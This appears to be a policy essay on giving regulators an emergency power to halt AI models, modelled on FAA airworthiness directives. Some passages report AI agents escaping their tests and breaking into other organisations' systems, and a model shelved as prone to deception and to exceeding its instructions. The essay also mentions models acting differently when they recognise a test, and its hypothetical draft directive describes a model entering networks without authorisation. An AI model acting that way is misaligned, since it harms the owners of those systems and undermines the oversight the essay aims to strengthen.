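The Commission could also draw on *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), which argues that Article 2(8) covers only the time before a company first deploys its AI, even internally. If staff were already using a model for their daily work, the company may have put it into service, at least if some of that use was in the EU. This argument works better for complete AI systems than for models, because the Act refers to putting *systems* into service. The Commission could also rely on its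 guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. Once a company releases a model, the testing it did before release might then fall under its duty to manage the model's risks.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, its power to stop a model is badly suited to an escape during testing. Withdrawing a model from the market has no effect if the model has not been released. The Commission could ask for better containment, but Article 93 does not clearly let it order a company to stop running an unreleased model on its own servers. The FAA can use an airworthiness directive to forbid test flights as well as commercial ones.

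### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped an AI service long before the AI Act applied. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, without a hearing. The Garante's reasons were that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, produced inaccurate statements about people, and did not check users' ages. The authority's president signed the order alone, under a rule for urgent cases, and it would have lapsed if the board had not ratified it. OpenAI could have challenged the order in court.

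The order therefore had all four features of an emergency directive, but it applied to data rather than to a model. OpenAI complied by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, but the underlying models kept running elsewhere, and Italians could still use GPT-4 through Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

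The Garante would find this harder to repeat against OpenAI. In 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so any member state's data protection authority could act against it. It now serves Europeans through an Irish company, which makes Ireland's authority the lead regulator. Under Article 66 of the EU's data protection law, another member state's authority can still act alone in an emergency, but only on its own territory and for up to three months.

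On 30 January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot. Two days earlier, it had asked them how they used data, and they had answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The order covered the companies' processing of Italian users' data, but not the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, which anyone could download. An Italian firm running its own copy sent no data to China and could lawfully continue using it.

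Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked access to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because users had been getting it to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January 2026, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines soon after. The governments acted through internet providers, so they did not need xAI's cooperation. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after promises of better safeguards.

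These blocks stopped ordinary connections to Grok, but users could get around them with a *virtual private network*, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. The blocks did not require xAI to change its model or switch it off, and it kept running for the rest of the world. The aviation equivalent would be closing a country's airspace to an aircraft without suspending its type certificate. A block is useful against a foreign company that ignores orders, but it has no effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

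### The American order of June 2026

The closest precedent so far for the emergency grounding of an AI model came under US export law. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by the next day the company had said it would disable both models for all customers.

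The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic halted them for everyone, presumably because it could not check every customer's nationality overnight, particularly when other companies had built the models into their own products. This shows that a developer that controls its own servers can stop a model about as fast as an airline can stop a fleet. It also shows that a legal power poorly suited to the task can affect many more people than its wording covers.

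The order was much weaker on the second feature, a stated finding. Anthropic said the government had given no specific details of its national security concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). Two days later, an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic disputed the government's rationale, and AFP's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) described many objections from others. Even if the concern was valid, an official's remarks to a broadcaster are a poor substitute for written findings. Even the FAA's 2019 order against the 737 MAX set out findings that an airline could have contested in court.

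Judicial review is also weaker for export controls than for FAA emergency orders. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the Commerce Department's export controls, exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and its provisions on judicial review. FAA emergency orders are also exempt from the public comment rules, but they remain subject to the judicial review provisions. A company could still argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, but it would have more difficulty arguing that the department had too little evidence.

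Export controls would also do little to stop an open-weight model. The department's regulations generally do not cover software and technology that anyone can obtain freely, so the power is strongest against developers that keep their weights private.

Later that month the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The government can make such a request without a finding, and a court has no order to review. OpenAI could legally refuse, but it knew what had just happened to Anthropic.

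### Other federal powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come at least in substantial part from abroad, and the transaction must involve a foreign interest, so the law would apply more easily to a Chinese company's AI service than to an American model used by Americans. The law also does not let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok. An AI company could argue that its model's answers are informational materials. The government could reply that an agent that breaks into computers does more than exchange information.

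The Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, is a poor fit for stopping an AI model because its purpose is to get things made. It lets the president put defence contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities. A president could perhaps use it to direct computing capacity away from a model, but a court would probably be sceptical of using it to shut one down. In 2023, President Biden used the Act's information-gathering provisions to make developers report on their largest models, under an order that President Trump later revoked.

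The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can require a company to delete a model, which is more permanent than grounding an aircraft. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models built from customers' photographs, and in 2022 it imposed a similar requirement on the company formerly called Weight Watchers. Both companies had agreed to settle. Without a settlement, the FTC must go through a hearing, or ask a federal judge for an injunction to stop the practice sooner.

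The FTC's legal test is also poorly suited to a sudden danger. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A model that exposes customers' data might meet this test. The case would be harder to make if the victims were strangers whose computers the model attacked, because the company could argue that they were not its consumers. Still, on 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny.

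### State laws and the November lawsuit

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Pistillo notes that this includes risks from the developers' internal use of models, whereas in Europe it remains an open question whether the law covers internal use. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But no state official can order a developer to stop a model, even after receiving a report of imminent danger.

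New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the prohibition. Under that prohibition, the developer would have made the first decision about whether it could release a model, and the attorney general would have had a clear legal ground for asking a judge to stop a release.

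Public Citizen and other nonprofits have asked a court for a much broader halt. On 12 November 2026 they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

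California judges can issue injunctions against unfair business practices. To get one, the nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property because of the practice, though the state's supreme court has let some organisations count the resources they spent responding to such a practice. They must then persuade a judge that developing a model can itself be an unfair practice. The executives' warnings are useful evidence that the danger is serious, but they describe the technology in general and do not identify a fault in any particular model.

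In 1979, Judge Robinson ordered the FAA to use its existing power to ground a single aircraft type, the DC-10. The San Francisco court, by contrast, would have to design the halt itself, decide which models count as the most advanced, and supervise five companies without its own inspectors. An injunction would also not stop developers outside the lawsuit. The court is therefore more likely to order something narrower, if it orders anything.

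## Whether an emergency directive could work for an AI model

Governments have stopped AI services by using privacy law and export controls, which legislators wrote for other purposes. Congress could instead write a statute modelled on the emergency airworthiness directive. The case that this would work rests on six premises:

1. A statute gives an official the power to halt a model and gives someone else a duty to obey.
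2. The official can quickly find that a model is unsafe, on incomplete evidence.
3. The people bound by the halt can in fact stop the model.
4. The government can check that they have stopped it.
5. The halt does less harm than waiting would.
6. Prompt review corrects the official's mistakes.

These conditions hold reasonably well for aircraft, although FAA inspectors missed Southwest's overdue inspections for months and courts usually rule after a grounding has ended. Whether they hold for AI models depends largely on who has the weights.

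### A power without a certificate

The FAA can suspend a type certificate because it issued one, and it can notify owners because they had to register their aircraft. No American agency certifies AI models, so an opponent could argue that an agency given the power to halt them would have no certificate to suspend.

The government's emergency power over railroads doesn't depend on whether it ever approved the train or the track. Under 49 USC 20104, the Secretary of Transportation may immediately order restrictions or prohibitions after deciding that an unsafe condition or practice has caused an emergency involving "a hazard of death or personal injury". The Secretary must base this decision on testing, inspection, investigation or research. Congress could create a similar power over AI models without first building a certification system.

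A statute for AI could not simply copy the existing wording. An AI agent that emptied bank accounts might injure nobody, so the statute would also have to cover some kinds of economic damage. Finding the companies to regulate would also be harder, because the United States has only several hundred railroads and the government knows where they are. An AI regulator would need at least a register of large developers and of companies that host models for others, and that register would still omit small firms and individuals running their own copies.

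### What an unsafe condition would mean

The second half of the FAA's test requires that the unsafe condition be likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. This is easy to meet for AI because all copies of the same weights have the same flaws, whereas aircraft of one type may differ in age, wear and maintenance.

Finding that an unsafe condition exists is much harder, because no regulator has approved a design for the model or set a minimum standard for its behaviour. If a model deceives a tester, there is no approved design or limit on deception to judge it against.

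The FAA does not need a breach of its standards to act either. It suspended the DC-10's certificate, although the design turned out to comply. But the FAA's engineers had a good idea of how an airworthy aircraft should behave. When they said Airmotive's cylinders failed too often, they could compare the failure rate with that of the original manufacturer's cylinders.

An AI regulator could use the developer's own published safety plan as a baseline. A breach would be fairly easy to prove, but the companies that promised most would face the most directives. Comparing the model with its competitors is fairer, and the American order of June 2026 suspending access to Fable 5 shows why the comparison matters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round the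 model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method found a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known, and the company said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. If that is right, halting Fable 5 alone made the public little safer. However, the comparison fails if every leading model has become dangerous, because none stands out.

A regulator could also estimate the harm directly, as the FAA does for airliners:

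*expected incidents = number of tasks × chance of a failure per task × chance that a failure causes serious harm*

Testing can't easily show that a model's failure rate is low enough. Suppose a model performs 10 million tasks a day and testers run it 10,000 times without seeing a failure. By a standard statistical rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of trials, or 3 in 10,000, which would mean up to 3,000 failures a day. To be reasonably confident that there were no more than ten a day, the testers would need about 3 million runs without a failure, and even these would prove little if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. Deliberate misuse is a worse problem, because an attacker who finds a working jailbreak will use it every time.

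A regulator could halt an AI model quickly and on incomplete evidence, because one well-documented failure is enough to show that a dangerous condition exists. Deciding when to let the model run again is harder, since showing that the danger has gone takes a huge number of tests or an outside barrier, like the steel box around the Boeing 787's batteries.

Congress could define an unsafe condition as credible evidence that a model can cause, or substantially help someone cause, deaths or damage on a large scale, and that its present safeguards do not reliably prevent this. Officials would still disagree about which evidence is credible and which safeguards are reliable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks such contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment science, and still wants the government to have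 the power. That seems right, since the FAA also had to guess how pilots would react to MCAS. But an AI regulator would start with very little of the accident data that the FAA has collected over decades and can use to correct its guesses.

### Who can stop the model

Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It shut off both models late that day, according to Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt. A company that hosts its own model can therefore obey a directive within hours.

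The developer of an open-weight model can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. California's legislature faced this problem in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required a developer to be able to fully shut down one of the largest models before training it, but this covered only copies and derivatives under the developer's control. A stricter requirement would in effect have banned open weights.

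A directive could still bind websites that distribute the weights, cloud companies that host them and businesses that use them. Whether that is enough depends on the source of the danger. If a model sometimes breaks into computers by accident, and law-abiding users account for 95% of its use, their compliance would remove about 95% of the risk. But someone who wants to use the model to design a biological weapon would ignore the directive, even if nearly everyone else obeyed it. An emergency directive is therefore least effective for an open-weight model that is dangerous only through deliberate misuse, and better drafting would not solve this problem.

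A directive would leave a different gap for hosted models, because a company could comply by withdrawing a model from the public and still use it internally to write code or train its successor. The company could also be training a more dangerous model that it has not released. An AI statute would therefore need to cover training and internal use expressly.

### Checking that it has stopped

Anyone can check whether a public chatbot still answers. Checking what a company does on its own servers takes inside access.

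Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving outside evaluators roughly the same access to AI companies as an employee has. Anthropic says it has begun working with some. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of these evaluators to bank regulators, arguing that bank regulators' monitoring works only because serious government penalties back it. This is a good objection to voluntary monitoring, but it also supports using a directive, because evaluators could then report a breach to an agency that can fine the company for each day the breach continues.

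Southwest's case shows that inspectors with legal authority can also fail if they grow too close to the company. The railroad statute has an unusual safeguard against official inaction, which lets a railroad worker who may face imminent physical injury sue to compel the Secretary to issue an emergency order if the Secretary has no reasonable basis for refusing. Engineers at an AI company are often the first to know that a model is misbehaving, but the people it harms may be outside the company. Congress could let employees report a breach directly to the agency and protect them from dismissal, and perhaps let them petition a court if the agency does nothing.

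No realistic check exists for open-weight copies in private hands. The government could search a large data centre but not every office with a few powerful computers.

### Whether stopping is safer than waiting

Besides harming hospitals and other services that depend on the model, a halt takes it away from defenders as well as attackers. If a company is using the model to find and repair weaknesses in its software, a sudden halt leaves those weaknesses unrepaired.

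A regulator deciding whether to halt a model would have to weigh the cost of the halt against the damage it might prevent. In his September 2026 essay, quoted by Downes (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose the damage would be $200 billion and halting the responsible model costs $100 million a day. The halt is worth its cost if each day of it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 2,000. If the halt reaches only half the model's copies, and so removes only half the danger, the chance of disaster without it has to be above 1 in 1,000 a day.

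Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten. But when the possible damage is this large, even a very small probability is enough to justify a short halt. It is a much weaker reason for a long one, because the losses from the halt grow every day and the regulator should be learning more in the meantime.

The objection that a halt hands the lead to a competitor is a serious one against a pause meant to slow the whole field, but it matters less for a directive about a specific flaw. Anthropic has argued, in a passage Downes quotes, that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without achieving much else. The MD-11, however, was grounded for a specific flaw even though Airbus might gain from it.

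Lifland's group estimates that if a company delays a training run by six weeks but continues its other research, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, though it thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. Halting a single run therefore makes sense mainly if the run itself is dangerous, for example because the model has started to act outside its limits during training.

### Review that comes in time

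The June halt lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Nobody outside the government had to be convinced that the danger had been real or had passed.

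An appeals court would rarely finish a case that quickly, but a specialist board could. The NTSB's judges have five days to rule on whether an aviation emergency exists, and an AI board could have the same deadline. Its members could ask whether the agency has credible evidence of the danger it describes, and whether a narrower order would deal with it. They wouldn't need to judge whether the model is safe, which might take longer than five days. In June, the question about a narrower order might by itself have led the government to explain why it had to suspend two whole models over one jailbreak.

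Secrecy is the greater obstacle. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a federal safety process whose details remain largely confidential. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has challenged that secrecy. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working jailbreak would help criminals. But a company can't respond to evidence it has never seen, so both the board and the company would need experts with security clearances.

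### Three cases

#### Agents that got out of their tests

The AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 had already broken into other organisations' systems, so finding an unsafe condition would have been straightforward. Each company could also have stopped its own model.

Deciding what to stop is harder. Withdrawing a model from the market might not have affected the testing. A useful directive would have forbidden the companies to run those agents without a stated level of isolation from the internet, while letting customers who only needed help with documents keep using the model. An evaluator inside the company could then have checked whether the agents were isolated to that level.

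A directive could have come too late, because a regulator that learns of an escape weeks afterward may find that the company has already repaired the test environment. The directive could still require other developers to make the same repair, but it would be useful here only if companies had to report escapes within hours.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's safety standard, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jackson (2026) explains in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not be the one to make such a decision.

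This resembles UPS grounding its MD-11s the day before the FAA did. A directive would have made OpenAI's choice a legal duty that OpenAI could not reverse. But the MD-11 was in service and 15 people had died, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra had not reached the public and had failed only OpenAI's own standard. That is hard to call an emergency unless staff were using the model in a way that could harm outsiders.

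An emergency directive could also backfire, because a company that faces a legal ban over poor test results has a reason to test less or to lower its standard. Compulsory tests by outsiders would reduce that incentive, but they belong to a system for approving models before release, with time to hear both sides. Jackson's argument therefore supports an approval system well but emergency powers only weakly.

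#### An open-weight model

Suppose researchers discover that Larch 4, the fictional open-weight model, can help a novice carry out a destructive cyberattack. The model has been available for two months, and thousands of people have downloaded it. The regulator has good evidence within a day and can send a directive to the main distributors and cloud companies that evening.

Most lawful use of the model might end within a week, but the people most likely to misuse it would keep their copies and would learn from the directive which model to look for. The FAA does not have this problem, because describing a cracked engine mount does not help anyone damage another aircraft. The regulator should probably warn the owners of vulnerable systems privately and give them a few days to install repairs before issuing the directive, although such a delay would be indefensible for an aircraft about to take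 off.

The directive couldn't be the main response, but it would still be worth issuing because it would keep businesses from building the model into new products and make large-scale use riskier for criminals.

### Proposals and their critics

Amodei has come closest to asking for an instrument of this kind. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, named the FAA as a model for AI regulation. Under his plan, qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If a model failed, its release could be "blocked or reversed". "Reversed" is the most relevant word here because it implies stopping a model that people already use.

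*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation but called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei now wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well, under a "well-defined administrative process" that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the essay, describes this power as close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a model that lacked matching safeguards even if no danger was imminent. Such a power would go well beyond an emergency directive. Parekh also notes that OpenAI's leaders called the same day for shared limits on AI capabilities but named no government enforcer.

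David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In remarks quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

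Sacks's argument is strong against audits and resident evaluators, which cost money whether or not a model is dangerous. The argument is much weaker against an emergency directive, which costs a company almost nothing until the agency finds something wrong. The registers and logs needed for enforcement would add some fixed costs, so a sensible statute would exempt small users. It could not fully exempt small models because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and strip of their guardrails.

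Liability is a poor substitute for an emergency directive. It compensates people only after they are harmed, if the company can pay, and deters only those who expect to be caught. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants regulation in addition to existing liability, and would not let a company escape liability merely by complying with the rules. Mowshowitz agrees. Aviation law is similar in that a grounding does not prevent anyone from suing the manufacturer.

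In 2016 the legal scholar Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems and limit the liability of those that passed, while leaving uncertified ones legal but strictly liable. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) went further, proposing that an agency could keep some algorithms off the market until their makers had proved them safe. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, questions whether governments have the technical means and institutions to make licensing work. That doubt applies less strongly to emergency powers, because an agency that investigates a few dangerous models a year needs fewer experts than one that approves every model.

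Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. A model bill published in 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, would have added emergency powers to a permit system. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. An emergency directive can avoid that mistake because it starts from a particular danger. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill for 2027, according to Parekh, but it would need the president's signature.

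### Speech, fair procedure and political misuse

#### Free speech

An AI company could argue that a halt is censorship, because a model produces text and publishing its weights is a form of expression. American courts have treated computer code as speech, and they are especially hostile to *prior restraints*, which stop speech before it happens. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function rather than its expressive content. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

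A directive against a model that breaks into computers would have a good chance of being upheld under this reasoning. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court even let New York close a bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. A directive against a model that explains how to make a weapon would be easier to challenge, because the explanation itself is the danger. A directive against a model that spreads unwelcome political opinions should fail, and the statute should prohibit it.

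#### Due process

The Constitution normally entitles a company to a hearing before the government takes its property, but the courts allow exceptions for urgent dangers. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a mine immediately. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. The Court also relied on the law's reasonably specific standards. An AI statute that copied the FAA's undefined term "unsafe condition" would be weaker on that point, because AI lacks the decades of engineering practice that give the term its meaning in aviation.

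#### Political misuse

An administration could use the power to punish a company it dislikes or help one it favours. Masnick reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, told the government about the jailbreak that led to the June order. Amazon also develops its own AI models. It may have acted responsibly, but its tip shows how easily a commercial rival could start such a process. Masnick also complains that venture capitalists who had accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models cheered when President Trump did it.

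Amodei's June essay proposes limiting the power to four named risks and adding protections against political favouritism. Written findings and quick review would also help. The best reply to the objection, though, is that the government has already halted two models under export law without giving the company specific reasons. A narrow power that required a stated finding would be better. But Congress would also have to stop officials from using the broader export power for the same purpose, or an administration with a weak case would choose it because it requires less justification.

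### A draft directive

The draft below uses the FAA's usual headings, adapted where they refer to flight, and adds a heading on review. It assumes that Larch 4, an AI model, has been breaking into computers when it can run code. The agency and the facts are invented.

> **Emergency Directive 2027-02-51: Larch AI, model Larch 4**
>
> **(a) Effective date.** This directive binds each recipient on receipt and everyone else on publication in the Federal Register.
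>
> **(b) Affected directives.** None.
>
> **(c) Applicability.** This directive applies to Larch 4, and to any model whose weights derive from it in whole or in part, when the model can run code or direct another program to run it.
>
> **(d) Subject.** Unauthorised access to computer systems.
>
> **(e) Unsafe condition.** On 14 January 2027, a copy of Larch 4 that was testing software entered two companies' networks without their authorisation. The agency reproduced similar behaviour in 3 of 40 isolated trials. The cause is under investigation. The condition could disable essential services and endanger life.
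>
> **(f) Compliance.** Complete each action within the time stated, unless already done.
>
> **(g) Required actions.** (1) Within 2 hours, disconnect the model from every tool that runs code, or stop the model. (2) Within 6 hours, suspend public downloads of its weights. (3) Within 24 hours, report any unauthorised access to the agency. Keep all logs.
>
> **(h) Special permits.** The agency may permit research and repair on computers with no outside connection.
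>
> **(i) Alternative methods of compliance.** Anyone may propose another method that provides an acceptable level of safety. The agency will answer hospitals, utilities and emergency services within 24 hours.
>
> **(j) Review and expiry.** Anyone bound may ask the review board to set this directive aside. The board will rule within 5 days. The directive ends after 30 days unless the agency renews it in writing, with reasons.
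>
> **(k) Related information.** A technical annex is available to the board and to representatives with security clearance.

Paragraph (e) gives a court facts to examine but omits how the model got into the networks. Three failures in 40 trials would be a very high failure rate for an aircraft part, but here they show only that the first break-in was not a fluke. Paragraph (g) gives distributors more time than users because suspending downloads does not stop copies already running. Someone who runs Larch 4 privately has the same duty as a cloud company but is much less likely to be caught ignoring it.

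### How long a directive should last

The FAA's emergency orders have no automatic end, but other American statutes contain more discipline.

| Power | What ends the measure | What keeps it in force |
|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency order, 49 U.S.C. 46105(c) | The FAA or a court | Nothing further |
| Railroad emergency order, 49 U.S.C. 20104 | 30 days, if a requested review is unfinished | A written decision by the Secretary that the emergency continues |
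| Clean Air Act emergency order, 42 U.S.C. 7603 | 60 days | A lawsuit by the Environmental Protection Agency, and then the court's permission |
| TSA emergency measure, 49 U.S.C. 114(l)(2) | 90 days | Ratification by the Transportation Security Oversight Board |

The 30-day limit on railroad orders applies only if someone asks for review. The 30 days run from the date of the order, so a railroad that waits until day 25 to ask leaves only five days for a decision. The Secretary, who issued the order, can also keep the order in force alone by signing a statement that the emergency continues. Requiring that statement still has some value, because the official who signs it has to look at the evidence again.

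A better feature of the railroad power is the requirement that every order include standards and procedures for obtaining relief. Railroads therefore know from the first day what they have to do to resume service, whereas MD-11 operators waited six months to find out. An AI agency may not know the remedy on the day of a halt, but it could at least specify the tests it will run and the results it would accept.

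The government lifted the June 2026 order before 30 days had passed, so none of these time limits would have ended it. For a hosted model, the five-day review matters more than the expiry date, because the developer may lose its customers to a competitor within two weeks.

Congress could make a directive expire after 30 days and let the agency renew it once on its own written finding. To extend it past 60 days, the agency would have to persuade a judge, as under the Clean Air Act, and either present evidence it did not have at the start or explain why none was available. If the danger had no remedy, the agency would have to propose an ordinary rule and take comments. The agency would probably have to do this for an open-weight model such as Larch 4, because its developer cannot recall the weights and the copies will be just as dangerous after 60 days.
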